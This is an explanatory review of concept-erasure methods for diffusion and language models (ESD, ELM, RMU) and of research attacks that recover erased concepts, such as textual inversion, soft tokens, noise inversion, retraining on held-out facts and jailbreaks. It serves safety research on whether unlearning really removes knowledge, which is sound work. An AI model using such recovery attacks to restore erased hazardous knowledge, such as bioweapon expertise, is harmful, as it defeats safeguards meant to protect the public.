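# Recovery attacks on self-conditioned concept erasure in diffusion models and language models

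## What is self-conditioned erasure, and what did its authors claim?

Concept erasure methods alter a trained generative model so that it stops producing a chosen thing, such as a living painter's style, nudity, or expert knowledge of biological weapons. Developers want them because retraining the model on data without the unwanted material is expensive and works less well than one might expect. Version 2.0 of Stable Diffusion, a public text-to-image model, took 150,000 GPU-hours to train on filtered data. In *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models*, Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023) counted 417 images with exposed body parts from version 2.0 on a set of test prompts, compared with 796 from version 1.4.

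Self-conditioned erasure uses a model's own predictions to train it away from a concept. The developer runs a frozen copy of the model with and without a description of the unwanted concept, and compares the outputs to find which way the concept pulls them. The developer then briefly trains a second copy further (fine-tuning) to push its output the other way. The main image method of this kind is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), from 2023. The main text method is Erasure of Language Memory (ELM). Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues modelled it partly on ESD in *Erasing Conceptual Knowledge from Language Models* (2024). Both methods come from David Bau's group at Northeastern University.

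A recovery attack is any procedure that makes a model produce a concept again after that concept has been erased. Attackers can search for unusual prompts, tamper with the intermediate states of generation, or train the weights a little further. The results help show whether the concept was removed or only suppressed. A suppressed concept no longer appears in ordinary output, but the information needed to produce it remains in the model. Removal means that restoring the concept is no easier than teaching it to a model that never learned it. The difference matters most when a developer publishes the weights, because anyone who downloads them can try all of these attacks.

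### How a diffusion model makes an image

A diffusion model makes an image by removing noise in small steps. During training, the developers add a known amount of random noise to a picture, and the network predicts that noise from the noisy picture. The loss is the squared distance between the actual noise and the prediction. To generate an image, the trained network starts from an array of random numbers, predicts the noise in it, subtracts part of that noise, and repeats until a picture remains. Different starting noise leads to different pictures.

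Stable Diffusion does this in a compressed space. An encoder compresses each image into a smaller array called the latent, the model does all its denoising on latents, and a decoder turns the finished latent back into pixels. A text encoder converts the prompt into vectors, which the denoising network's cross-attention layers use at every step. The noise prediction therefore depends on the partly denoised latent x, the step t and the prompt c, so we write it as ε(x, c, t). With an empty prompt, we write it as ε(x, t) and call it the unconditional prediction.

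ESD relies on the fact that moving a noisy image in the direction opposite to the predicted noise makes it more probable according to the model. Up to a scale factor, this direction is the gradient of the log probability, which statisticians call the score. Because adding logarithms corresponds to multiplying the quantities themselves, adding and subtracting noise predictions roughly amounts to multiplying and dividing probability distributions.

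### Classifier-free guidance

A diffusion model that simply uses its prompted prediction tends to follow the prompt loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans described in 2022, is the usual cure. It needs a small change in training: at random, the developers blank out the prompt, so that a single network learns to predict noise both with a prompt and without one. At generation time the network then makes both predictions at each step, and the sampler combines them:

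guided prediction = ε(x, t) + α [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

The bracket holds what the prompt adds to the prediction. Seminar slides also titled *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025) explain that a scale of 0 ignores the prompt, a scale of 1 gives the ordinary prompted prediction, and anything above 1 exaggerates the prompt's effect. Suppose the unconditional prediction for one number in the latent is 0.2 and the prompted prediction is 0.8, so the prompt adds 0.6. At α = 7.5, the scale at which the ESD experiments measured general image quality, the guided prediction is 0.2 + 7.5 × 0.6 = 4.7.

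The name "classifier-free guidance" refers to an older technique that used a separate classifier to measure how well the emerging image matched the label and push it towards a better match. By Bayes' rule, the difference between the model's noise predictions with and without the label provides the same information, so the generative model in effect already contains a classifier and doesn't need a separate one.

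### The ESD target

ESD moves this arithmetic from generation into training and reverses its sign. Gandikota and colleagues begin with the distribution they would like the new model to have. Let P(x) be the original model's probability of producing an image x, and P(c|x) the probability that the image shows the concept c. The desired distribution is

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c|x)^η

where η (eta) sets the strength of the erasure. Take two images that the original model produces equally often, one of which shows the concept with probability 0.9 and the other with probability 0.01. At η = 1 their weights become 1/0.9 and 1/0.01, or about 1.1 and 100, and the first image's share drops from a half to about 1%. It does not drop to zero, and at no finite η would it. The target makes the concept improbable, which is a weaker thing than making it impossible.

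Bayes' rule again replaces the classifier term with quantities the model already supplies, and the target for the noise prediction under the concept's prompt becomes

target = ε(x, t) − η [ε(x, c, t) − ε(x, t)]

With the same numbers as before, 0.2 and 0.8, and η = 1, the target is 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4. ESD therefore trains the model towards a value as far below the unconditional value as its old prediction was above it. At η = 3, the target would be −1.6.

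In each training step, the edited copy partly denoises a latent under the concept's prompt, stopping at a random point. The frozen original predicts the noise in that latent twice, once with the concept's prompt and once with an empty one, and the two predictions give the target. The edited copy then predicts the noise under the concept's prompt, and the optimiser adjusts its weights to bring that prediction closer to the target. Erasure takes a thousand steps, with one latent in each. The developer supplies the concept's name but no images.

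The loss trains only the model's prediction for the concept's prompt. In *train-esd-class.py*, an adapted copy of the training code that a third party posted on Hugging Face, the edited model's prediction enters the loss once per step, with the concept's name as input, and no other term keeps the predictions for the empty prompt or any other prompt from changing. If the erasure also covers synonyms, misspellings and indirect descriptions, it does so because the model uses the same weights for those prompts.

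Guidance at generation time then enlarges the effect. If the unconditional prediction stays near 0.2 while the prompted one has moved to −0.4, a scale of 7.5 gives 0.2 − 4.5 = −4.3, where the original model gave 4.7. In ordinary use, the erased model therefore steers strongly away from the concept, but much of this effect comes from the sampler, which anyone who has the weights can change. The target also discards no information, since the original 0.8 can be calculated from 0.2 and −0.4. This does not by itself prove that the edited weights still hold the concept, because a real network matches its target only approximately and its unconditional prediction drifts during training. But the formula gives no reason to expect that the weights have lost it.

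### ESD-x and ESD-u

The result depends heavily on which weights the training changes. The prompt enters the network through the cross-attention weights. Other weights, such as those of the self-attention layers (which relate one part of the image to another), contribute to the look of a car whether or not the word "car" appears in the prompt. Gandikota and colleagues therefore propose two variants. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention weights, and ESD-u changes only the other weights. In the Hugging Face copy of the script, the setting that corresponds to ESD-u also leaves unchanged the output layer and the layers that encode the time step.

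The choice between ESD-x and ESD-u depends on what the developer wants to erase. When ESD-x erases Van Gogh, his style disappears from images whose prompts name him, and other painters' styles stay nearly unchanged. ESD-u also removes traces of his style from images in other artists' styles. This broader effect is a defect when erasing a style, but the authors want it when erasing nudity, so they use ESD-u for that because a model can produce nudity from prompts that never mention it.

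Before any attack, the method works well, though unevenly. On 4,703 prompts from the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark, ESD-u at η = 1 cut the number of images with exposed body parts from 796 to 134. For styles, 13 participants rated on a five-point scale how confident they were that a picture came from the same artist as five genuine works. Pictures from ESD-x models averaged 1.12, against 3.21 for unedited Stable Diffusion and 3.85 for the artists' real work. The panel was small, but each participant gave about 170 answers and the gap is wide.

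Whole classes of objects were harder to erase. On average over ten classes, an image classifier recognised the intended object in 78.2% of the original model's pictures and in 12.6% after erasure. Recognition fell from 99.6% to 0.4% for French horns, but only from 73.8% to 54.2% for churches. In the failures, the edited model left out a distinctive detail, such as the cross on a church, but still drew the building. Recognition of the nine classes that each edit should have spared also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%.

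Raising η erases more of the target concept but also does more damage to unrelated ones. At η = 1, 3 and 10, the nudity edit removed 83%, 88% and 92% of cases, while accuracy on unrelated objects fell by 7%, 14% and 34%. The authors usually set η to 1.

### The same idea for text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. A sampler picks one and appends it to the text, and the model runs again. Unlike a diffusion model, a language model does not gradually refine noise, but changing the prompt before a passage still changes the probabilities of the tokens in it. This makes guidance possible, because one can run the model on the same passage after two different prompts and compare the probabilities.

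ELM compares an expert with a novice. The frozen original model processes a passage about, say, dangerous pathogens three times: as it stands, after an introduction that presents the writer as an expert in the subject, and after one that presents a novice. Each run yields a probability for every possible next token, and Gandikota and colleagues combine them into a target:

P_target(X) ∝ P(X) × [P(X | novice) / P(X | expert)]^η

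Erasure lowers the probability of tokens that an expert would be more likely to write than a novice, and raises the probability of tokens more typical of the novice. The example below uses a three-token vocabulary with invented probabilities. At η = 1, we multiply each original probability by its novice-to-expert ratio, which gives 0.225, 1.0 and 0.4, and then divide each product by their sum, 1.625.

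| | Token A | Token B | Token C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| After the novice introduction | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| After the expert introduction | 0.8 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Novice-to-expert ratio | 0.375 | 3.33 | 4 |
| Target at η = 1 | 0.14 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Target at η = 10 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Target at η = 500 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |

Token A, the expert's choice, falls from 0.6 to 0.14, and token B takes the lead.

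The ELM paper treats the novice as optional, and replacing the novice with the plain model turns the formula into ESD's desired distribution. For the three tokens, that version gives 0.36, 0.48 and 0.16 at η = 1, a milder shift in the same direction. The novice gives the edited model a target to move toward, whereas ESD's formula specifies only what to move away from.

### Three losses and a small adapter

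ELM uses three losses, while ESD uses one. ELM also needs two collections of training text, one about the subject to erase and one of harmless material. For biology, it used 5,000 passages of at most 700 characters from a published corpus of relevant texts, and for cybersecurity it used 1,000.

The erase loss pulls the edited model's next-token probabilities towards the target on the dangerous passages. The retain loss keeps them close to the original model's probabilities on the harmless ones. A small model that has learned only to avoid expert tokens tends to produce gibberish when the subject comes up, so the authors add a fluency loss. They first have the original model write continuations under the guided probabilities, then train the edited model on those continuations. The fluency loss counts only the tokens in the continuations, not those in the dangerous prompt.

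Tests on Zephyr-7B, a language model with seven billion parameters, show what each loss contributes. Without the erase loss, the model's score on hazardous biology questions stays at its original level. Removing the retain loss reduces its general knowledge to the level of guessing. Without the fluency loss, the erasure still works but the model's text becomes incoherent. Two much larger models, Qwen2.5-32B and Llama3-70B, stayed fluent without the fluency loss.

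Gandikota and colleagues describe the ideal erased model as one that behaves as if it had never encountered the concept. Their fluency training, however, inserts a stock reply that calls the subject harmful and proposes something more fun, and the model learns to continue from there. The erased Zephyr accordingly answers questions about viruses with chatter and requests for a different topic. A model that had never encountered viruses would have no basis for changing the subject. To do so reliably, the network has to detect in some form that the topic has come up, so this behaviour fits suppression at least as well as removal.

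ELM leaves the original weight matrices unchanged and adds a correction to each affected matrix, using a technique called low-rank adaptation. Each correction is the product of two thin matrices, whose shared inner dimension, the rank, is 4. For a square matrix with 4,096 rows and columns, ELM therefore trains 32,768 numbers instead of almost 17 million. The corrections are in layers 4 to 7 of Zephyr-7B, because earlier research had traced much of a model's factual knowledge to its early and middle layers and because early layers worked better in the paper's own trials. The adapter file in Bau Lab's public release, *elm-zephyr-7b-beta*, is 5.25 megabytes, while the full model takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter.

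The adapter's low rank is partly a way to limit damage to the model's general knowledge. Training the same layers without the low-rank restriction lowered the biology score further, to 25.4%, but it also lowered the score on a general knowledge test to 45.2%, compared with 56.6% with the adapter.

### An exponent of 500

The ELM paper reports η = 500 for all experiments after the initial trials, whereas ESD usually uses η = 1. The two values aren't directly comparable, because η multiplies a difference between noise predictions in ESD and a difference between log probabilities in ELM. Still, 500 is surprisingly large if the ELM formula is taken literally.

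The bottom rows of the table show why. As η grows, the original probabilities matter less, and nearly all the probability goes to the token with the highest novice-to-expert ratio. Token C overtakes token B at an η of about 6, and at 500 it is roughly 10^39 times as likely as B, even though C was the least likely of the three tokens for both the original model and the novice. In a real vocabulary of tens of thousands of tokens, the top token could easily be one that is very improbable after both introductions, and slightly more so after the expert one. Such a target trains the model to produce a single token at each position rather than to write like a novice.

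Whether ELM's training aimed at such an extreme target depends on how the code applies η. If the code clips or rescales the ratios before raising them to a power, the target would be much gentler at the same nominal setting, and the written equation doesn't show whether it does. The trained models' behaviour is mixed evidence. Without the fluency loss, Zephyr produced gibberish, as one would expect from a one-token target, but the two largest models still wrote good prose, which is harder to reconcile with such a target. In the ELM paper's trials, lower values of η weakened the erasure. In any case, it would be unwise to treat ELM as 500 times stronger than ESD, or to attribute a difference in their robustness to η alone.

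### ELM's scores before any attack

The main test for ELM is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP), a set of four-option questions on subjects such as biosecurity and cybersecurity. The questions serve as a proxy for hazardous knowledge, so researchers can measure it without asking for dangerous instructions. Random guessing scores 25%. The authors used MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam in academic and professional subjects, to check whether erasure damaged other knowledge.

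| Model | WMDP biology, before → after | WMDP cyber, before → after | MMLU, before → after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 64.4 → 29.7 | 44.3 → 27.2 | 58.5 → 56.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 67.6 → 28.7 | 44.3 → 26.4 | 59.7 → 55.4 |
| Llama3-8B | 71.2 → 33.3 | 45.3 → 26.6 | 62.1 → 57.2 |
| Llama3-8B-Instruct | 71.3 → 32.2 | 46.7 → 27.2 | 63.7 → 61.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 82.7 → 33.1 | 61.8 → 27.1 | 80.8 → 78.4 |
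| Llama3-70B | 82.4 → 33.7 | 54.8 → 28.2 | 77.7 → 75.2 |

On Zephyr-7B, ELM reduced the biology score from 39.4 points above guessing to 4.7 points above it, removing about 88% of the margin, and lowered the MMLU score by 1.9 points. The larger models ended a little further from chance. ELM was less successful with fiction. Erasing the Harry Potter books from Llama-2-7B Chat lowered accuracy on questions about them from 66.4% to 38.3%, which left about a third of the margin above guessing.

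Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), an earlier text method, scrambles a model's internal activations when the subject comes up and uses no guidance. On Zephyr-7B it does about as well as ELM on the questions, scoring 30.5% in biology and 57.5% on MMLU, but ELM's answers are more fluent. A second language model was used to measure the answers' perplexity, which is how unpredictable the text is, so lower values indicate more fluent text. ELM scored 10.9, RMU 24.8 and the unedited model 6.0.

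A low score on such questions shows that the model no longer picks the right letter when the question is in the standard form. This is good evidence that the edit changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence about what the weights contain, because suppressing the knowledge and removing it would both produce a low score.

### What the authors claimed

Both papers made claims that went beyond their scores for ordinary use. In the abstract of the ESD paper, Gandikota and colleagues contrast the method with filters and other measures that act during generation, and conclude that ESD "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". Elsewhere they write more cautiously that users cannot easily circumvent it, and the ESD project page describes it as "not easy to circumvent". But they also write in the paper that the method removes the concept from the parameters and so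 makes the weights safe to distribute.

The argument for this is that ESD changes the weights themselves, leaving no separate part to delete. The first release of Stable Diffusion came with a safety filter in separate code, which users could switch off in seconds. Guidance that steers away from nudity during generation can be switched off too. ESD therefore has a real advantage against attackers who would try nothing more than disabling a filter. But the concept may remain in the weights, and the paper's main experiments could not rule this out because they used ordinary prompts: artists' names, names of objects and a public collection of risky requests. None of them involved an adversary who adapts to the edit.

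Gandikota, Feucht and colleagues set a stricter standard for ELM and tested it harder. Their criterion of "innocence" requires that the erased knowledge cannot be recovered by any prompt or by direct examination of the model's internal states. They ran automated prompt attacks and trained probes, small classifiers that read information from internal activations, and reported that neither recovered the knowledge, though a brief round of retraining brought some of it back. The abstract of the version published at the NeurIPS conference (2025) credits ELM with "strong robustness to adversarial attacks". The longer paper's impact statement is more guarded, warning that erasure may create a false sense of security because a model could retain harmful knowledge that the paper's measurements do not detect.

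## How can an attack show that knowledge survived, and was not taught by the attack?

A recovery attack can succeed either because the knowledge survived the erasure or because the attack supplied it. Telling these apart requires a control, which some attack experiments lack.

### What the attacker can change

Input-only attackers change what goes into the model, not the model itself. On a hosted service, that means typing different words. Someone with a copy of the model can also use its gradients to find input vectors that bring the concept back, even if those vectors match no real words. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, assumed this second kind of attacker, who has the weights, knows the erasure method, can find example images and has a fair amount of computing power. They did not let the attacker alter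 the weights, because training on enough images of the concept would trivially bring it back.

Access to internal states lets an attacker read or change the model's intermediate computations. In a diffusion model, these states include the starting noise and the partly denoised latents. For example, *Memories of Forgotten Concepts* (Rusanovsky, Malnick and colleagues, 2024) searched for starting noise from which an erased model would produce a given picture. In a language model, the internal states include the activations that a probe reads. Finally, an attacker with access to the weights can train them further.

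An edit that withstands attacks using one kind of access to the model may fail against attacks using another. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, point out that probes do poorly on models edited with RMU, but jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's restrictions) still extract the information.

### Comparing with a model that never learned

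To tell whether knowledge was removed or only suppressed, we need to compare the model with another, most naturally one trained on the same data without the unwanted part. *SoK* (Ren, Xing and colleagues, 2025), a survey of unlearning in language models, treats this retrained model as the ideal and defines unlearning as matching its output as closely as possible. But matching output doesn't prove removal, because a suppressed model could match the retrained one on every prompt anyone tries and still hold the knowledge in its weights.

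Deeb and Roger therefore define removal in terms of the weights. They use the question of whether the World Health Organization was founded in 1948 or 1949. The answer is 1948, but suppose it had been 1949, and the developer had trained a model on documents with that date and then erased the fact. If the erasure really removes the fact, nobody could tell from the edited weights which date the documents contained. With Y for the answer, θ for the trained weights and U for the erasure procedure, removal is complete when

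I(U(θ); Y) = 0

where I is the mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about the other. The definition applies only to facts that are practically impossible to guess, since general knowledge is enough to rule out a founding date a million years ago.

Nobody can calculate this quantity for a real model. As a practical substitute, researchers can run the same attack on the erased model and on a model that never learned the concept. If the attack elicits the concept more easily from the erased model, some knowledge of it survived. If there is no difference, the attack provides no evidence of survival, even if the output looks good.

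Ren and colleagues argue that methods that train a low-rank adapter, as ELM does, cannot truly erase anything because the original weights stay frozen. This is clearly right while the adapter remains a separate file, because deleting the file undoes the edit. But a developer can add the adapter's changes to the original weights and publish only the sum. Experiments are needed to show whether an outsider can then recover the knowledge.

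### Attacks that supply the knowledge

The most direct way for an attack to teach the knowledge is to train the model on the erased concept itself. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) describes an attack that restored erased concepts in image models with DreamBooth, a fine-tuning technique that teaches a model a subject from example pictures. However, DreamBooth is meant for subjects the model has never seen, so this result is weak evidence that the knowledge survived unless the same training works less well, or more slowly, on a model that never learned the concept.

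An attack can also supply knowledge through the input. Concept Inversion, an attack by Pham and colleagues, uses textual inversion. It takes a few pictures of the erased concept (6 for a style, 30 for an object) and adjusts the vector of one made-up word until the erased model, given that word, predicts the noise in those pictures well. The model's weights stay fixed. But textual inversion can also introduce new concepts to a model, so Pham and colleagues checked whether it could produce something the model had never learned.

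Researchers trained two diffusion models from scratch on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, one with all ten digits and the other without zeros. Textual inversion worked much worse on the model trained without zeros. They also tested textual inversion on four film characters in Stable Diffusion 1.4. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in LAION-5B, a very large public collection of web images. Gwen Stacy appears rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 doesn't appear at all because his film came out after the dataset. The attack produced much worse pictures of Gwen Stacy and Spider-Man 2099 than of the other two.

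These controls give the attack only limited support. Pham and colleagues present them as sample pictures without scores, so they can't be compared with the success rates in the main experiments. A model trained on nine digits also has far fewer visual elements to combine than Stable Diffusion, which might assemble a passable church from towers, windows and stone walls even if it had never seen one. The ideal control would be a full-size model trained without churches, but training one is expensive. The attack does make it harder to supply the concept through the input, because a single vector for each object had to work across 500 generated images.

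### Soft tokens that make a model output anything

Language models offer a clearer example of the problem. A soft token is an input vector that the attacker optimises directly, so it need not match any real word. Ren and colleagues warn that soft tokens can make a model output knowledge it was never trained on, a finding from *Soft Token Attacks Cannot Reliably Audit Unlearning in Large Language Models* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2025).

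Chen and colleagues tested two chat models, Llama 2 (7 billion parameters) and Llama 3 (8 billion), on TOFU, a set of questions and answers about invented authors. They compared the unmodified models with copies trained on the answers, and with copies trained on the answers and then put through one of seven erasure methods. For each question, they counted the soft tokens they had to append before the model gave the target answer.

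| Average soft tokens needed | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Never trained on the answers | 3.07 | 3.11 |
| Trained on the answers | 2.95 | 3.21 |
| Trained, then erased (seven methods) | 3.06 to 3.40 | 3.11 to 3.33 |

No difference between any two versions of the same model was statistically significant. The counts vary so much from question to question that the test could have missed a small difference. Still, the attack got the answers from the unmodified models, which had never been trained on them, about as easily as from the easiest of the erased models.

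The same method even produced random strings, with one soft token yielding 150 characters and ten yielding more than 400. Chen and colleagues drew from 94 characters, so each one carries about 6.6 bits of information and 150 carry about 980. A soft token for these models is a vector of 4,096 numbers, which at 16 bits each can store 65,536 bits. The text can therefore come from the vector, with the model only decoding it. A real token from Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 carries only about 15 bits, and Chen and colleagues suggest that attacks limited to real tokens may be better suited to auditing because they are weaker.

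The attacker also has to know the target text beforehand, because the attack optimises towards it. In Concept Inversion, by contrast, the vector has to produce new pictures of a concept rather than reproduce one fixed output.

### Starting noise can hide a picture

An attack that chooses the starting noise has even more room to supply the picture itself. For Stable Diffusion 1.4, the noise is an array of 4 × 64 × 64 numbers, the same size as the latent that the decoder turns into the picture. An attacker who works backwards from a target picture could therefore end up encoding that picture in the noise.

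The attack in *TINA* (2026) uses the erased model with an empty prompt to trace a picture of the erased concept back to a starting noise, then generates forwards again. The paper calls a successful reconstruction "definitive proof" that the visual knowledge persists. *TINA+* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by the same group, undermines that claim by running the attack on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing. With 50 target pictures for each concept, classifiers still recognised Van Gogh's style in 60% of the reconstructions and Taylor Swift in 88%.

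The arrays that the attack found on the random network had far too little energy (the sum of their squared values) to be real noise. Xiang and colleagues added a penalty for such arrays and changed how the search begins, and both rates fell to zero. This is an improvement, but a random network is a lenient control. The result shows that the corrected attack needs a network that has learned something about pictures, but that might be only what pictures in general look like. A network trained on everything except Van Gogh would be a much harder test.

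As a different safeguard, Rusanovsky and colleagues compare the plausibility of the recovered noise with that of noise recovered for ordinary photographs. However, they count a concept as remembered whether the model's ability to produce it comes from training or from generalisation. Their measure therefore can't distinguish a model that still holds what it learned about churches from one that could piece a church together without that knowledge.

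### Retraining on some facts and testing on others

Deeb and Roger rely less on a never-trained model by keeping the tested knowledge out of the attack. They randomly divide facts that reveal nothing about one another into two sets, T and V. The developer erases both sets from the model. The attacker then retrains the model on T, and the test covers only V.

Suppose the erased facts include that Juan Carlos I became King of Spain in 1975 and that Pac-Man came out in 1980. An attacker retrains the model on the date for the king and then asks about Pac-Man. The first date gives no clue to the second, so if accuracy on such questions rises well above guessing, the information must have already been in the weights rather than learned from the retraining. Retraining on some erased facts can still help recover others, because the erasure may have trained the model to get such questions wrong in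 general, and retraining on some of them can reverse that tendency for all of them.

Deeb and Roger built three datasets of knowledge that models acquire in their original training: dates of twentieth-century events, categories of MMLU questions with little overlap, and a filtered version of WMDP. The filtering removed questions that might share facts, leaving 785 of 3,260. In each run, the attacker retrained the model on 628 questions and the test used another 157. The erasure used plain sentences, while retraining and testing used multiple-choice questions with four options.

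They applied three erasure methods, mostly to the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The first was RMU. The second, gradient difference, trains the model to predict the unwanted text badly and other text well. The third trains it on wrong answers. They set the strength of each method so that accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell by no more than 5%.

Their recovery rate is the erased model's accuracy on V after retraining, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same retraining. It was at least 88% for every method on all three sets. When they strengthened RMU until accuracy on the knowledge to be kept fell to 25%, retraining still restored high accuracy on the erased dates. They also attacked the version of Zephyr-7B that RMU's developers had released and recovered most of the lost accuracy.

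Most of the knowledge survived, but the 88% recovery rate somewhat overstates the recovery because it doesn't subtract the score expected from guessing. If the original model scored 60% and the erased model scored 53% after the attack, the rate would be 88%, but random guessing alone would give a rate of 42%.

For a stricter check, Deeb and Roger paired random names with random birth years, so that no fact can reveal another. A model that had never seen these pairs scored at most 31.2% on V after retraining on T. That is slightly above the 25% expected from guessing, but it is the best result from a range of training settings, so some of the excess may be luck.

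When Deeb and Roger taught a model the birthdays and then erased them, the results differed from those for knowledge from the original training. The recovery rate stayed high for RMU but was below 35% for gradient difference and for training on wrong answers. They suspect that fine-tuning makes relatively superficial changes, which are easier to reverse. If so, tests like TOFU, which teach a model invented facts and then erase them, may make erasure look more robust than it is for knowledge from the original training.

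The result of a retraining attack can depend heavily on whether the facts are independent. In an early version of the birthday set, a few names accidentally appeared more than once with different dates, and retraining seemed to recover the erased information. After a reviewer asked about duplicates, Deeb and Roger replaced them, and most of the recovery disappeared for two erasure methods, gradient difference and training on wrong answers.

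They also tested whether the method recovers knowledge that is certain to have survived erasure. They taught a model the birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then froze that half and erased the birthdays by training only the second half. The birthdays therefore had to remain in the first half, although accuracy on them had fallen to 35%. Retraining on T brought accuracy on V back to 83%.

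A positive result from this test is strong evidence that knowledge survived, but a negative result is weaker evidence that it was removed. If an erasure method hid each fact in a different part of the network, retraining on some facts might not reveal the others. The test also doesn't suit broad skills such as programming, which don't divide into independent facts. Deeb and Roger did not test ELM or any other method that uses guidance.

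### The closest image counterpart

Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024), in *Unstable Unlearning*, come closest to this design for images. In one experiment, they erased 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, fine-tuned the model on 250 pictures of ten other celebrities, and then prompted it for the erased ones. Most of the erased faces came back when the erasure method was ESD.

Faces suit this test well. Pictures of Elizabeth Taylor don't show what Andrew Garfield looks like, so the fine-tuning could hardly have taught the model his face. The argument is weaker for object classes, which share parts and settings. The experiment also differs from Deeb and Roger's because the ten celebrities used for fine-tuning had not been erased. A strict equivalent of their test would erase 100 faces, retrain on 80 of them and test the remaining 20, ideally with a comparison to a model that had never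 seen any of the 100.

### The recovered fraction

Attack experiments use many different scores. The recovered fraction puts them on a common scale:

recovered fraction = (score after attack − score after erasure) / (score before erasure − score after erasure)

The recovered fraction is the score the attack regains divided by the score erasure removed. It is 0 if the attack regains nothing and 1 if it restores the original score. In Pham and colleagues' experiment on ten object classes, a classifier recognised the intended object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures, 0.2% after erasure with ESD and 60.1% after the Concept Inversion attack. The recovered fraction is therefore 59.9 / 77.7, or 77%.

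| Object | Original | After ESD | After attack | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of ten classes | 77.9 | 0.2 | 60.1 | 77% |
| Church | 79.6 | 0.8 | 87.4 | 110% |
| Cassette player | 6.4 | 0.2 | 6.2 | 97% |
| Golf ball | 96.2 | 0.0 | 28.6 | 30% |

The fraction recovered varies widely around the average, and a high fraction doesn't always mean the attack succeeded in practice. The attack restored almost all of the original accuracy on cassette players, but the classifier had recognised very few of them before erasure. The score after erasure also depends on who does the erasing. Pham and colleagues' own ESD models for objects scored 0.2%, whereas the ESD paper reported an average of 12.6%.

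Random guessing scores 25% on a four-option multiple-choice test, but almost zero when an image classifier chooses among a thousand classes. The subtraction in the formula largely cancels this floor, but the usable range is still narrower on the multiple-choice test, so chance matters more. ELM lowered Zephyr's cybersecurity score from 44.3% to 27.2%, a drop of 17.1 points. A chance gain of 3 points would count as an 18% recovery there, compared with 4% for the ESD objects.

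The church result exceeds 100% because a vector optimised on pictures of churches can produce more recognisable churches than the plain word does. Such a vector might also raise the original model's score. Researchers can correct for this by attacking the original model too and using that score as the ceiling, much as Deeb and Roger do when they retrain the original on T.

The floor needs a similar correction. It should be the score that the same attack achieves on a model that never learned the concept. If Concept Inversion scored 20% on a model that had never seen the ten objects, the recovered fraction for ESD would fall from 77% to 69%. If it scored 50%, the fraction would fall to 36%.

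## Can an optimised prompt bring back an erased image concept?

ESD trains the model's response to a single input, the concept's name, so the obvious attack that leaves the weights unchanged is to look for a different input that still produces the concept. In 2023 and 2024, researchers tried using vectors that match no real word, searching over real words, and summing several prompts, mostly on Stable Diffusion 1.4. All three methods worked on ESD to some degree.

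### Learning a new word for the concept

Concept Inversion, the attack by Pham and colleagues, keeps the erased model's weights fixed and fits the vector of one made-up word to a few example pictures. It minimises the ordinary training loss of a diffusion model, the average of

‖n − ε(x, v, t)‖²

where n is the added noise, x the noisy latent and v the vector of the made-up word. After 1,000 steps, or 5,000 for faces, the attacker writes the made-up word wherever the erased name would have gone.

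Pham and colleagues attacked the seven erasure methods for Stable Diffusion that they knew of in September 2023. ESD, Selective Amnesia, Forget-Me-Not and Ablating Concepts fine-tune the weights. Unified Concept Editing calculates new cross-attention weights from a formula. Negative Prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion leave the weights unchanged and steer generation away from the concept. The table gives average accuracy over ten object classes. The unedited model produced recognisable images of these classes 77.9% of the time.

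| Method | After erasure | After attack | Recovered fraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 0.2 | 60.1 | 77% |
| Unified Concept Editing | 2.9 | 59.4 | 75% |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 | 45.5 | 58% |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 | 44.6 | 55% |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 | 40.3 | 44% |
| Negative Prompt | 28.6 | 76.2 | 97% |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0 | 79.5 | 103% |

The methods in the last two rows leave the weights unchanged, so the concept is certainly still there, which makes these rows a useful reference. Standard textual inversion failed against both methods, but when Pham and colleagues included the steering in the attack's loss, the attack recovered practically everything. Recovery against ESD was about a fifth lower. However, among the five methods that change the weights, ESD erased the concept almost as thoroughly as any, and the attack recovered the most from it.

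Low recovery does not always mean good erasure. The attack recovered almost no churches, chain saws or spaniels from models erased with Forget-Me-Not, but Pham and colleagues warn that models that resist the attack can also produce poor images for prompts unrelated to the erased concept.

They also tested faces, styles and nudity. For Brad Pitt and Angelina Jolie, a celebrity detector recognised 90.9% of the unedited model's pictures, 0.4% after ESD and 60.7% after the attack. For styles, 50 people gave 96 ratings each on a five-point scale. The average over all seven methods rose from 1.31 after erasure to 3.7 after the attack, which was higher than the rating for the unedited model. Some of the 3.7 probably came from the paintings used in the attack and not from the model, because a vector fitted to six paintings by an artist can carry details of the style that the artist's name does not.

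The nudity result has a similar problem. Pham and colleagues put the made-up word in front of all 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts benchmark, and the average count of exposed body parts rose from 26 to 171. The unedited model averaged 100, but it received the prompts without the added word, so 100 is not a fair upper limit.

### Does erasure only filter the input?

Pham and colleagues suspect that all seven methods act as input filters. If so, an edit breaks the link between the concept's name and images of it, but the rest of the model can still generate the concept when given a different vector.

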